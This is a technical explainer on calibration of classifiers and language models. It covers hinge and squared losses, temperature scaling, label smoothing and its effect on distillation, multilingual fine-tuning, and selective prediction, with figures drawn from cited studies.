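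This happens because the hinge loss has the same slope at every margin below its threshold. Seventy labels push the margin up and thirty push it down with equal force per label, so it rises all the way to 1. The truncated quadratic loss is also a one-sided cap with the same threshold, but its upward push weakens as the margin nears 1 while its downward push strengthens. The two balance at $m=0.4$, and at $m=2q-1$ in general, so we can recover the probability as $q=(1+m)/2$.

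| Loss | Best margin, 70% favour A | 99% favour A | 100% favour A | Recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 | 4.6 | infinite | $\sigma(m)$ |
| Brier loss on $\sigma(m)$ | 0.85 | 4.6 | infinite | $\sigma(m)$ |
| Absolute error on $\sigma(m)$ | infinite | infinite | infinite | none |
| Squared loss on the margin | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1 | $(1+m)/2$ |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1 or more | $(1+m)/2$ |
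| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 or more | none |

All four combinations occur, so we can't infer from whether a loss has a finite target whether the probability can be recovered from its optimum. The table also shows that "squared loss" can mean two things. Squared loss on the margin has a finite target, while squared loss on the probability $\sigma(m)$ is the Brier loss, which equals $1/(1+e^m)^2$ when the label favours A. This is the Savage loss from the previous section, and its optimum on consistent labels is at infinity.

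Getting a correct probability from a margin depends as much on the conversion as on the loss. At 99% agreement, the best margin $m$ under the squared loss is 0.98. The formula $(1+m)/2$ converts this to 0.99, but a developer who applies the sigmoid out of habit gets 0.73.

*Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) examines the tradeoff between recovering probabilities and predicting from few training examples. A support vector machine with the hinge loss can make its predictions from a fraction of its training examples, which makes it fast. With enough data and suitable settings, that fraction is about twice the lowest possible error rate. The truncated quadratic loss lacks this advantage wherever labels are noisy. Mixtures of the two fall in between. One that is two-thirds hinge and one-third truncated quadratic recovers probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75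 but can't distinguish 0.8 from 0.99. Bartlett and Tewari proved that no loss in the family they studied has this advantage anywhere in the range where it recovers probabilities.

To get probabilities from a support vector machine, Platt (1999) trained the machine first and then fitted a sigmoid, $\sigma(az+b)$, to its score $z$. This method, now called Platt scaling, chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise log loss on held-out data and leaves the classifier unchanged. It can only use information that the scores still contain. If every score had reached its ideal value of 1 or −1, no choice of $a$ and $b$ could distinguish an example with a probability of 0.51 from one with a probability of 0.99. Scores learned from limited data usually vary, so the sigmoid can assign them different probabilities.

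### Why a proper loss still gives overconfident models

A 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%, compared with LeNet's 4.9%. Across their image and text datasets, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown that size caused this.

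The log loss used to train these networks is proper, but properness concerns the average loss over all possible outcomes, and training uses a finite sample. If a prompt appears only once, each outcome's observed frequency is 1 or 0, whatever its true probability, and a model with enough capacity moves towards that frequency. The Brier loss has the same weakness.

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers, including Muon, which evens out the sizes of the gradient's components. The network trained with Muon had unusually large training margins. Its ECE on the training images was near zero because it was nearly certain of its answers and nearly always right, but it was severely overconfident on test images.

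Under a proper loss, a model is close to calibrated if no gradual adjustment of its probabilities could reduce its expected loss by much. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved this and its converse in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) uses this result to explain why base language models, which have had only pretraining, are often calibrated. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. If each answer is treated as either right or wrong, lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the average log loss on those questions by about 0.023. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement if the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to write. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only part of this argument, but their measurements fit it. They repeatedly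 sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. On four datasets, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

The condition concerns loss on new data, so it fails for a classifier trained long after its validation loss starts to rise. Shrinking all of that classifier's logits is a simple change that would lower its loss on new data, but it would not lower the training loss.

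### Overconfidence with the right model and plenty of data

It would be natural to blame all of this on models large enough to memorise their labels. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* proves that a milder form occurs without memorisation. The theorem covers logistic regression without weight decay. The $d$ input features follow independent Gaussian distributions, and the labels come from a true logistic model with weights $w^*$, so the fitted model has exactly the right form. The number of examples $n$ is much larger than $d$, and both grow in a fixed ratio. The calibration error at a predicted probability $p$ is

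$$\Delta_p = p - P(y=1 \mid \text{prediction}=p)$$

In this limit, $\Delta_p$ is positive for every $p$ between 0.5 and 1. When $d/n$ is small, $\Delta_p$ is approximately $C_p\, d/n$, where $C_p$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $d$ or $n$, so doubling the number of examples for the same features roughly halves the overconfidence.

Textbook theory keeps the number of features $d$ fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows. The error is then about equally likely to be positive or negative, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The consistent bias towards overconfidence appears only when $d$ is a non-negligible fraction of $n$, which is arguably the more realistic case.

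Part of the reason is that the fitted weight vector points in a slightly wrong direction, so an input with a high score under the fitted weights tends to have a lower score under the true ones. Suppose the fitted and true weight vectors both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. When the model predicts a probability of 0.9, its score is 2.20. The true score averages only 1.98 and varies around that value from input to input, and the true probability averages about 0.87. The model is overconfident even though its weight vector has the right length. Fitted weight vectors are usually too long, which adds to the error.

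In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the theoretical curves nearly matched the measured ones. Logistic regression was also overconfident outside the theorem's assumptions, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes. It was more overconfident on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model than on the real labels.

Overconfidence isn't inevitable, however. The proof depends on the sigmoid flattening out as the score rises above zero. With a specially built curve that first steepens, the fitted model was underconfident, but only for predictions between 0.5 and 0.51. Weight decay also generally reduces the error. The result shows that predictions can be too confident even when the loss is proper, the model is correct and the optimum is finite. It doesn't give a figure for a deep network, where the ratio of weights to examples doesn't have the same meaning.

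### Squared loss against cross-entropy

If cross-entropy leads to overconfidence on finite data, a developer could try the squared loss on the scores instead. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, tested whether this lowers accuracy. They trained 28 combinations of model and dataset with squared loss, using settings that other researchers had published for cross-entropy, but changed the learning rate and, on tasks with 42 or more classes, rescaled the loss. Averaged over five random starts, squared loss was as good or better on 22 of the 28 tasks, including 12 of 14 in language and 7 of 8 in speech recognition. Most differences were small. A fine-tuned BERT (an early language model) scored 90.6% with either loss on a question-answering task, and 83.8% with squared loss against 82.1% with cross-entropy on a small paraphrase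 dataset. Cross-entropy did slightly better in vision. Hui and Belkin did not study calibration.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured calibration in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*. They used points on a sphere as the training targets for the classes, spaced as far apart as possible, and converted outputs to probabilities with a linear formula like $(1+m)/2$. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 95% with both cross-entropy and squared loss, but expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.8% with cross-entropy and 0.97% with squared loss. On CIFAR-100, squared loss reduced ECE from 9.4% to 6.8% but lowered accuracy by about one point.

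They also proved that the squared loss recovers the true probabilities in extremely wide networks. They argue that cross-entropy can't, because a network whose scores have a limit can't reach the infinite log-odds that a probability of 1 requires. But that limit would make cross-entropy underconfident, whereas in their experiments it was overconfident.

The same experiments tested robustness to small image changes designed to cause errors. Under one common attack, a CIFAR-10 network kept 30.5% accuracy when trained with squared loss and 8.8% with cross-entropy. Under a stronger set of attacks, accuracy was 4.1% and 2.7%, which shows that much of the first gap depended on the weaker attack. In networks trained on attacked images, squared loss kept an advantage of about three points even under the stronger attacks.

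*Cut your Losses with Squentropy* compared both losses with a hybrid called squentropy. For $C$ classes and correct answer $y$, it is

$$-\ln p_y+\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq y} z_j^2$$

Squentropy's first term is cross-entropy, and its second, a squared term, holds the wrong answers' logits near zero. It had the best or joint best accuracy on 24 of 34 tasks, and a lower ECE than either pure loss on 26 of the 32 tasks with calibration results. It was also better calibrated than cross-entropy on 83 of 121 small tabular datasets. But the squared term doesn't apply to the correct answer's logit, which cross-entropy still pushes up without limit, so the loss with the best calibration in this comparison has an unbounded target.

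| Task | Cross-entropy ECE | Squared loss ECE | Squentropy ECE | How squared-loss scores became probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.6% | 75.0% | 1.4% | softmax, target 1 |
| Text, 20 classes | 16.2% | 69.2% | 10.5% | softmax, target 1 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 17.9% | 12.7% | 10.9% | softmax, target 10 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 8.2% | 6.3% | softmax, target 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues | 2.8% | 0.97% | – | linear formula |
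| CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues | 9.4% | 6.8% | – | linear formula |

The 75-point gap between accuracy and confidence on MNIST comes almost entirely from converting the logits to probabilities with softmax. Squared loss with a target of 1 trains the correct logit towards 1 and the other nine towards 0, which softmax turns into a confidence of $e/(e+9)$, or 0.23. The network's accuracy was 97.7%, so the gap is about 75 points. With a target of 10, softmax would give 0.9996. A developer can therefore make a squared-loss model's confidence very low or close to 1 by choosing the target and the conversion.

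These experiments are from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used models that are small by today's standards. Morosini and colleagues repeated the squared-loss test in 2026 and again found systematic underconfidence, which they attribute to the loss not being proper. That explanation is right when softmax converts the logits to probabilities, but the linear conversion removes the problem.

The choice of proper loss seems to matter little in other recent tests, which compare log loss with the Brier loss. The Brier loss is proper but has no finite target in the logits. In *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025), a Transformer trained on the Brier loss had a slightly better Brier score than one trained on log loss (0.1609 against 0.1638) but slightly lower accuracy (72.95% against 73.63%). *h-calibration* (2025) used each loss to correct trained classifiers and found neither consistently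 better across 17 calibration measures.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found a remedy that leaves training alone. Temperature scaling, a one-constant version of Platt scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer freezes the trained network and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. Neither changes the ranking, so accuracy stays the same.

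Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 6.3% to 2.0% for a DenseNet on ImageNet. Vector scaling, which fits a separate scale and offset for each class, did about as well (1.3% on the CIFAR-100 network). Matrix scaling, which also mixes the logits of different classes, has so many constants that it overfitted the held-out data and raised ECE to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues concluded that most of the miscalibration was one-dimensional. This fits the account of training in which growing weights inflate all the logits together.

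One objection to finite targets is that changing the loss may be unnecessary if a single constant, fitted after training, can correct a model's confidence. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports this objection. The researchers trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including classifying X-rays from different hospitals, and crossed five training methods with ten corrections applied afterwards. They concluded that special training for calibration is unnecessary when developers apply a correction afterwards. However, the five training methods did not include the squared loss.

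One reply is that the constant fits only the data on which the developer chose it. Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test data came from the same distribution, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists the need to refit after the data distribution shifts as a limitation of the method. A chat assistant's users ask about almost anything, so it's hard to collect held-out questions that match theirs. But this doesn't clearly favour a new loss. Roschewitz and colleagues tested real shifts, such as a change of scanner, and got the most robust corrections by adding a small amount of unrelated data to the held-out set. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the original data.

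A second reply is that a single temperature cannot correct every error. Suppose a model is 90% confident on history questions and right on 70% of them, and 70% confident on arithmetic and right on 90%. A temperature of 2.6 corrects the history answers but lowers confidence on arithmetic to 58%. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty, notes that vector scaling can correct errors that differ between classes. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) computes a temperature for each prediction. The fitted temperatures varied widely, which suggests that a single one is often too coarse. Both methods still make their corrections after training. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) provides evidence for changing the training itself, citing experiments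 in which data augmentation or a regularised loss beat temperature scaling alone.

A correction that uses only the logits must assign the same confidence to any two questions with the same logits, even if the model understands one and has memorised a wrong answer to the other. Different training could give the two questions different logits, which is the best reason to look beyond temperature scaling.

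Raw ECE is a poor way to test whether finite targets improve calibration, because rescaling the logits can remove much of the error. Dividing the MNIST network's logits by 0.17, for example, would raise its typical confidence from 0.23 to about 0.98 and remove nearly all of its 75% ECE. A fairer comparison of squared loss with cross-entropy would first fit a temperature to each model and then measure the remaining calibration error, including on data from a different source.

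## Label smoothing: how it works, what it improves and what it costs

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. Label smoothing tries to prevent overconfidence during training, and it does so by changing the labels while keeping cross-entropy as the loss. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced it for image classifiers. An ordinary label gives the correct class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. With $K$ classes and a smoothing amount $\varepsilon$, the targets become

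$$q_{\text{label}} = 1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad q_{\text{other}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

### The optimal gap

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a class's logit is the model's probability for that class minus the target. All the derivatives are zero when the model's probabilities equal the targets. The best margin of the labelled class over each other class is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their targets:

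$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K} = \ln\left(1+\frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

| Classes $K$ | Example | Best margin at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | two candidate answers | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | ImageNet | 9.1 | 0.90 |
| 128,000 | vocabulary of a large language model | 14.0 | 0.90 |

A margin of 14 is less extreme than it looks, because the other 127,999 tokens together still have a tenth of the probability. With a margin of only 4.5 over each of them, the labelled token would have a probability of 0.0007.

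*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the smoothed loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus $\varepsilon(z_{\text{label}}-\bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average logit. Cross-entropy pushes the labelled logit up with strength $1-p_{\text{label}}$, while the extra term pushes it down with constant strength $\varepsilon(1-1/K)$. The two forces balance at the target. Past it, the downward push is stronger, so the optimum is finite and the target is two-sided.

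*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured how far the top score was above the average of the rest in two image classifiers, one trained with smoothing and one without. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical value and fewer of them were extreme.

### A fixed amount of doubt

Label smoothing gives the labelled class the same target probability in every example, however easy or hard the example is. Suppose one photograph clearly shows a cat, and another is so blurred that 60% of people would call it a cat and 40% a dog. If each appears once in a ten-class dataset with the label "cat", the target is 0.91 for both. That is too low for the clear photograph and much too high for the blurred one.

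Now suppose many people label each photograph. The average target for a class with true probability $\pi$ is $(1-\varepsilon)\pi+\varepsilon/K$, so a model that fits the data perfectly gives the clear cat 0.91 and the blurred one 0.55. It is underconfident on both. As with the squared loss, we could recover the true probability from the optimal output, here by computing $(p-\varepsilon/K)/(1-\varepsilon)$, but users normally take the model's probability $p$ at face value.

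In practice, smoothing can still improve calibration because it counteracts the overconfidence that comes from fitting a finite sample. The right amount of smoothing depends on how large that overconfidence is, so a developer has to tune $\varepsilon$ on held-out data rather than treat it as an estimate of the model's error rate.

### Image classification and translation

Szegedy and colleagues proposed label smoothing to improve accuracy. They argued that a label of 1 encourages overfitting and pushes the logits so far apart that the network adapts less easily. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The method then became standard in image classifiers and translation systems.

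Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, tested its effect on calibration:

| Task | ECE, ordinary labels | ECE, ordinary labels plus temperature scaling | ECE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% ($\varepsilon=0.05$) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% ($\varepsilon=0.1$) |
| English to German, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% ($\varepsilon=0.1$) |

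Smoothing removed much of the calibration error in all three cases, and temperature scaling removed slightly more. On CIFAR-100, the smoothed network was well calibrated even though its training target was about 0.95 and networks of this kind classified only about 73% of test images correctly. This happened because test images are less typical of their class than training images, so the network's confidence on them spread well below the target.

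As with the squared loss, it is fairer to compare the two models after fitting a temperature to each. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) did this for classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested on corrupted versions of its images. Before the correction, some smoothing gave the best calibration, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. Afterwards, the classifier trained without smoothing was the best calibrated. Much of the benefit for ECE therefore seems to come from smaller logits, which a developer can also get by dividing the logits by a constant.

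Temperature can't reproduce everything smoothing does, however. In the translation experiment, smoothing improved BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, and the ordinary model didn't match that score at any temperature. But the smoothed model had a worse log loss than the ordinary one at every temperature tested, probably in part because smoothing trains the model to give some probability to tokens that make no sense in the context.

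#### Tight clusters and distillation

Müller and colleagues also looked at the network's last internal layer, whose output determines the logits. We can think of each class as having a template there, and an image closer to the template gets a higher logit for that class. Smoothing trains the network to give all the wrong classes equal logits, so each image should sit close to its own class's template and equally far from all the others. In their plots, the training images of a class formed broad clusters with ordinary labels and tight ones with smoothing, even where accuracy barely changed. The tight clusters lose information about how images resemble other classes, such as which pictures of a beaver look a bit like an otter.

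Distillation depends on that information because it trains a small student model to match a larger teacher's probabilities, including those of wrong answers. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout (a method that randomly switches off parts of the network) had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Training the teacher with smoothing instead of dropout lowered its error rate to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

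Later researchers disputed how generally label smoothing interferes with distillation. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but pointed out that smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which can make them easier to distinguish. It concluded that smoothing and distillation are compatible. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) traced part of the disagreement to the distillation temperature. With a smoothed teacher and a high temperature, the student's representations of a class spread towards those of similar classes.

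The developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 distilled several specialist models into one, so the question could matter for language models too, but these experiments don't settle it. Müller and colleagues note that their translation model predicted only about 80% of the training tokens correctly, so a student could learn from a teacher's mistakes with or without smoothing. That model also had a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens but only 512 dimensions in its last layer, too few to place all the templates at equal distances.

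### Fine-tuning language models

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) studied supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses. They first used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to compare released language models before and after instruction tuning. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to an answer option. The tuned models were visibly overconfident, whichever tuning dataset their developers had used.

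They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B, which have about 7, 8 and 2 billion parameters, on three instruction datasets. The runs used either ordinary labels or smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The models saw five solved examples before each test question. The ECE on MMLU was:

| Tuning data | Mistral-7B, ordinary → smoothed | LLaMA3-8B, ordinary → smoothed | Gemma2-2B, ordinary → smoothed |
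|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4% → 9.4% | 11.3% → 7.3% | 34.3% → 12.5% |
| Tulu3Mixture | 9.6% → 2.8% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 34.1% → 2.0% |
| OpenHermes | 7.1% → 1.4% | 3.8% → 1.6% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

Accuracy changed by about one point at most. The pattern was the same on HellaSwag (common sense) and ARC-Easy (school science questions), and smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons. Two of the 27 may not be independent, because the HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma tuned on Alpaca are identical to the third decimal, which looks like a copying error. The main results don't include a temperature-scaled model, so they show only that smoothing is better than doing nothing, which is an easier test than the ImageNet comparison.

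Huang and colleagues attribute the damage from instruction tuning to a loss of variety in the model's internal features. They rely on an earlier theorem that bounds the calibration error on unfamiliar data, where the bound tightens as the features become less dependent on one another. They also prove that smoothing is equivalent to a mild prior belief that all answers are equally likely, and argue that this keeps the features varied. This account fits poorly with the tight clusters that Müller and colleagues saw, and an upper bound on an error can't show what caused it. A simpler explanation is that ordinary cross-entropy usually has no finite optimum on fine-tuning data, and smoothing supplies one.

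#### Why smoothing does less for some small models

Smoothing helped smaller models less. Among LLaMA3 models tuned on the same data, it clearly improved the calibration of the 8-billion-parameter model but did much less for the 3-billion and 1-billion models.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to two numbers: the hidden size $D$, which is the length of the vector from which the model computes its logits, and the vocabulary size $|V|$. If each entry of that vector has a limited size, the length of the whole logit vector is at most $\rho\sqrt{D}$, where $\rho$ depends on the weights and on the limit. A short logit vector can't put one token far above all the others, so the entropy has a floor. For a large vocabulary, the highest probability that a token can reach is roughly

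$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{1+|V|\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

If $\rho\sqrt{D}$ is 10 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, no token can have a probability above 0.15. Doubling the hidden size with the same $\rho$ raises this limit to 0.92, and doubling the vocabulary as well lowers it to 0.84. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very overconfident. Because label smoothing can only reduce confidence, it has little to correct in such a model.

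The evidence for this is mixed. Gemma2-2B has a small hidden size (2,304) and a vocabulary of 256,000, so the theory predicts little overconfidence, yet it had the highest ECE on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's soft-capping, which limits the size of the logits. But by their own formula, smaller logits should raise the entropy floor and make the model less able to be overconfident. The floor also depends on $\rho$, which training can change. Hidden size and vocabulary size may well matter, but they aren't enough to predict which models will benefit from smoothing.

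Smoothing also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. Efficient implementations of ordinary cross-entropy avoid storing the full table of logits, but many of them don't support smoothing, which needs the sum of all logits at each position. Huang and colleagues wrote code that computes this sum in small blocks. On a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma2-2B, their code used 1.2 GB of memory and took 73 milliseconds, compared with 16 GB and 62 milliseconds for a compiled standard version.

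Better calibration doesn't necessarily bring higher accuracy. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested five smoothing amounts between 0.03 and 0.20 when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to use software tools. Accuracy rose by at most about three points, and for some amounts it fell below that of ordinary fine-tuning. A soft target that varied with the model and the context did better, which suggests that spreading the smoothed probability evenly over the vocabulary limits the benefit.

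### Calibration in other languages

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether smoothing also helps in languages that are rare or absent in the tuning data. They tested three models on GlobalMMLU (42 languages, four options per question) and MMLU-ProX (29 languages, up to ten options). The figures below are ECE averaged over languages before tuning (base), after ordinary tuning, and after tuning with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

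| Model and tuning data | GlobalMMLU: base → tuned → smoothed | MMLU-ProX: base → tuned → smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 5.1% → 31.7% → 4.4% | 4.0% → 17.1% → 8.7% |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3Mixture | 5.1% → 18.5% → 4.3% | 4.0% → 10.0% → 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 4.1% → 5.3% → 4.3% | 15.0% → 13.2% → 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3Mixture | 4.1% → 6.6% → 4.6% | 15.0% → 12.9% → 10.7% |
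| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 2.3% → 7.1% → 3.2% | 14.3% → 15.9% → 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu3Mixture | 2.3% → 7.3% → 3.8% | 14.3% → 16.3% → 14.8% |

On GlobalMMLU, tuning worsened every model's calibration, and label smoothing brought it back close to the base model's. In Yoruba, which the tuning data didn't include, ordinary tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing reduced the excess confidence.

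The results on MMLU-ProX are more mixed. Tuning improved Mistral's calibration, contrary to the general claim that instruction tuning makes calibration worse. Smoothing lowered Llama's calibration error by only 0.6 and 1.5 points and left it near 15%. The effect of tuning on accuracy also varied more than the overall conclusion of "marginal or non-existent" gains suggests. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-ProX, for example, rose from 13.7% to 25.3% with OpenHermes.

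### The main cost: worse ranking of errors

Many uses of confidence depend on order. A hospital might let a model handle the cases it is most sure of and send the rest to a doctor. Researchers call this selective classification, or selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. To summarise the trade-off in one number, they sort the $N$ answers by confidence and average the error rate over every possible cut-off:

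$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\text{error rate among the } i \text{ most confident answers})$$

AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. If a model gets one of four answers wrong, the AURC is 0.06 when the wrong answer has the lowest confidence and 0.52 when it has the highest.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet and a model that labels each pixel of street scenes, varying only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate on accepted cases when the models accepted most of them, but raised it when the models could reject more. With the error rate limited to 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers had to reject almost every image. In the street scenes, one smoothed model mistook part of a pavement for road with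 high confidence, while the model trained without smoothing made the same mistake with much lower confidence.

They then mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes, which the classifiers hadn't seen in training, and kept the most confident 10% of predictions, or 9,088 images:

| Smoothing | Errors kept, ResNet-50 | Of these, sketches | Errors kept, ViT-S-16 | Of these, sketches |
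|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 74 | 125 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 296 | 260 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 774 | 549 | 357 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 647 | 548 | 294 |

With smoothing at the usual setting of 0.1, the ResNet kept nearly three times as many errors as without it, and most of the increase came from unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues also found that AURC was higher with smoothing on two small business datasets and on film reviews, although the review classifier's overall error rate was lower.

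#### How the gradient causes it

Smoothing replaces each probability $\pi$ with $(1-\varepsilon)\pi+\varepsilon/K$, which lowers high probabilities but keeps them in the same order. A model that fitted its smoothed targets perfectly would therefore rank its answers as before, so the damage to the ranking must come from examples that the model hasn't fitted well.

Xia and colleagues subtracted the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy from that of the smoothed loss to isolate what smoothing adds. For the model's top logit, the difference is

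$$\varepsilon\left(1-P_{\text{error}}-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the top answer is wrong. A positive value pushes the logit down. With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the extra push is 0.0999 downwards if the top answer is certainly right and 0.0001 upwards if it is certainly wrong. Smoothing thus lowers the model's confidence in its correct answers and leaves its confidence in its wrong answers almost untouched. Two predictions that would otherwise have equal confidence can end up in the wrong order.

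The measurements support this account. Among predictions with the same top probability, the ResNet trained with label smoothing had higher top logits when it was wrong than when it was right, whereas the ordinary network showed little difference. The effect was weaker on the small business datasets. Xia and colleagues think this is because networks fit simple data more evenly.

Zhou and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis by splitting the smoothing term into two sums. The first covers classes scoring below the labelled class and limits its margin over them. The second covers classes scoring above it, so it is present only when the model is wrong, and it falls as the wrong answer's lead grows. On ImageNet, a small Transformer was 74.2% accurate with ordinary labels and 75.9% with smoothing. Accuracy was 76.0% with only the first sum and 73.6% with only the second. Their alternative, MaxSup,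 penalises the top logit instead of the labelled class's logit and reached 76.1%. These accuracy figures don't establish that MaxSup ranks errors better.

Language models probably face the same problem, since even good ones often rank another token above the one that comes next in their training text. The two sets of fine-tuning experiments measured calibration and accuracy, so they don't show whether the smoothed models became worse at ranking their mistakes.

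#### The repair

The top logits of a smoothed classifier still contain a clue about which answers are wrong, and logit normalisation makes use of it. Xia and colleagues subtracted the average logit from every logit and divided the result by

$$\lVert z\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_k |z_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The largest normalised logit then replaced the top probability as the confidence score. They chose $p$ from 1 to 8 on held-out images.

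Suppose only the top two logits matter. If they are 10 and 8 on one image and 20 and 18 on another, softmax gives the top answer a probability of 0.88 both times. With $p=5$, the normalised scores are 0.945 and 0.911, so the answer with the higher raw logit ranks lower. In a model trained with label smoothing, that answer is more likely to be wrong. Normalisation recovered most of the lost performance in smoothed models. It made little difference to models trained on ordinary labels, where a higher top logit doesn't indicate a likely error in this way. The normalised score isn't a probability, so a developer who also wants calibrated confidence would need to convert it.

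### Why lower ECE and better ranking can conflict

ECE averages over groups of answers, whereas ranking compares individual answers with each other. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, point out that neither guarantees the other, and an invented test with 100 questions shows how far apart they can be. Both models get 80 answers right:

| | More confident group | Less confident group | ECE | Errors among the 60 most confident |
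|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 answers at 0.99, all right | 30 answers at 0.90, 10 right | 17.7% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 60 answers at 0.85, 51 right | 40 answers at 0.725, 29 right | 0% | 9 |

Model 2 is perfectly calibrated, but Model 1 is far more useful for deciding which answers to check. A developer can also fix Model 1's calibration by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.90 with 0.33, which keeps the order the same. Rescaling can't help Model 2 in this way, because its confidence scores don't separate its nine errors from 51 of its correct answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes more generally that rescaling confidence without changing the order leaves measures of selective prediction unchanged. Losing some of the ranking can therefore be worse than having a high ECE.

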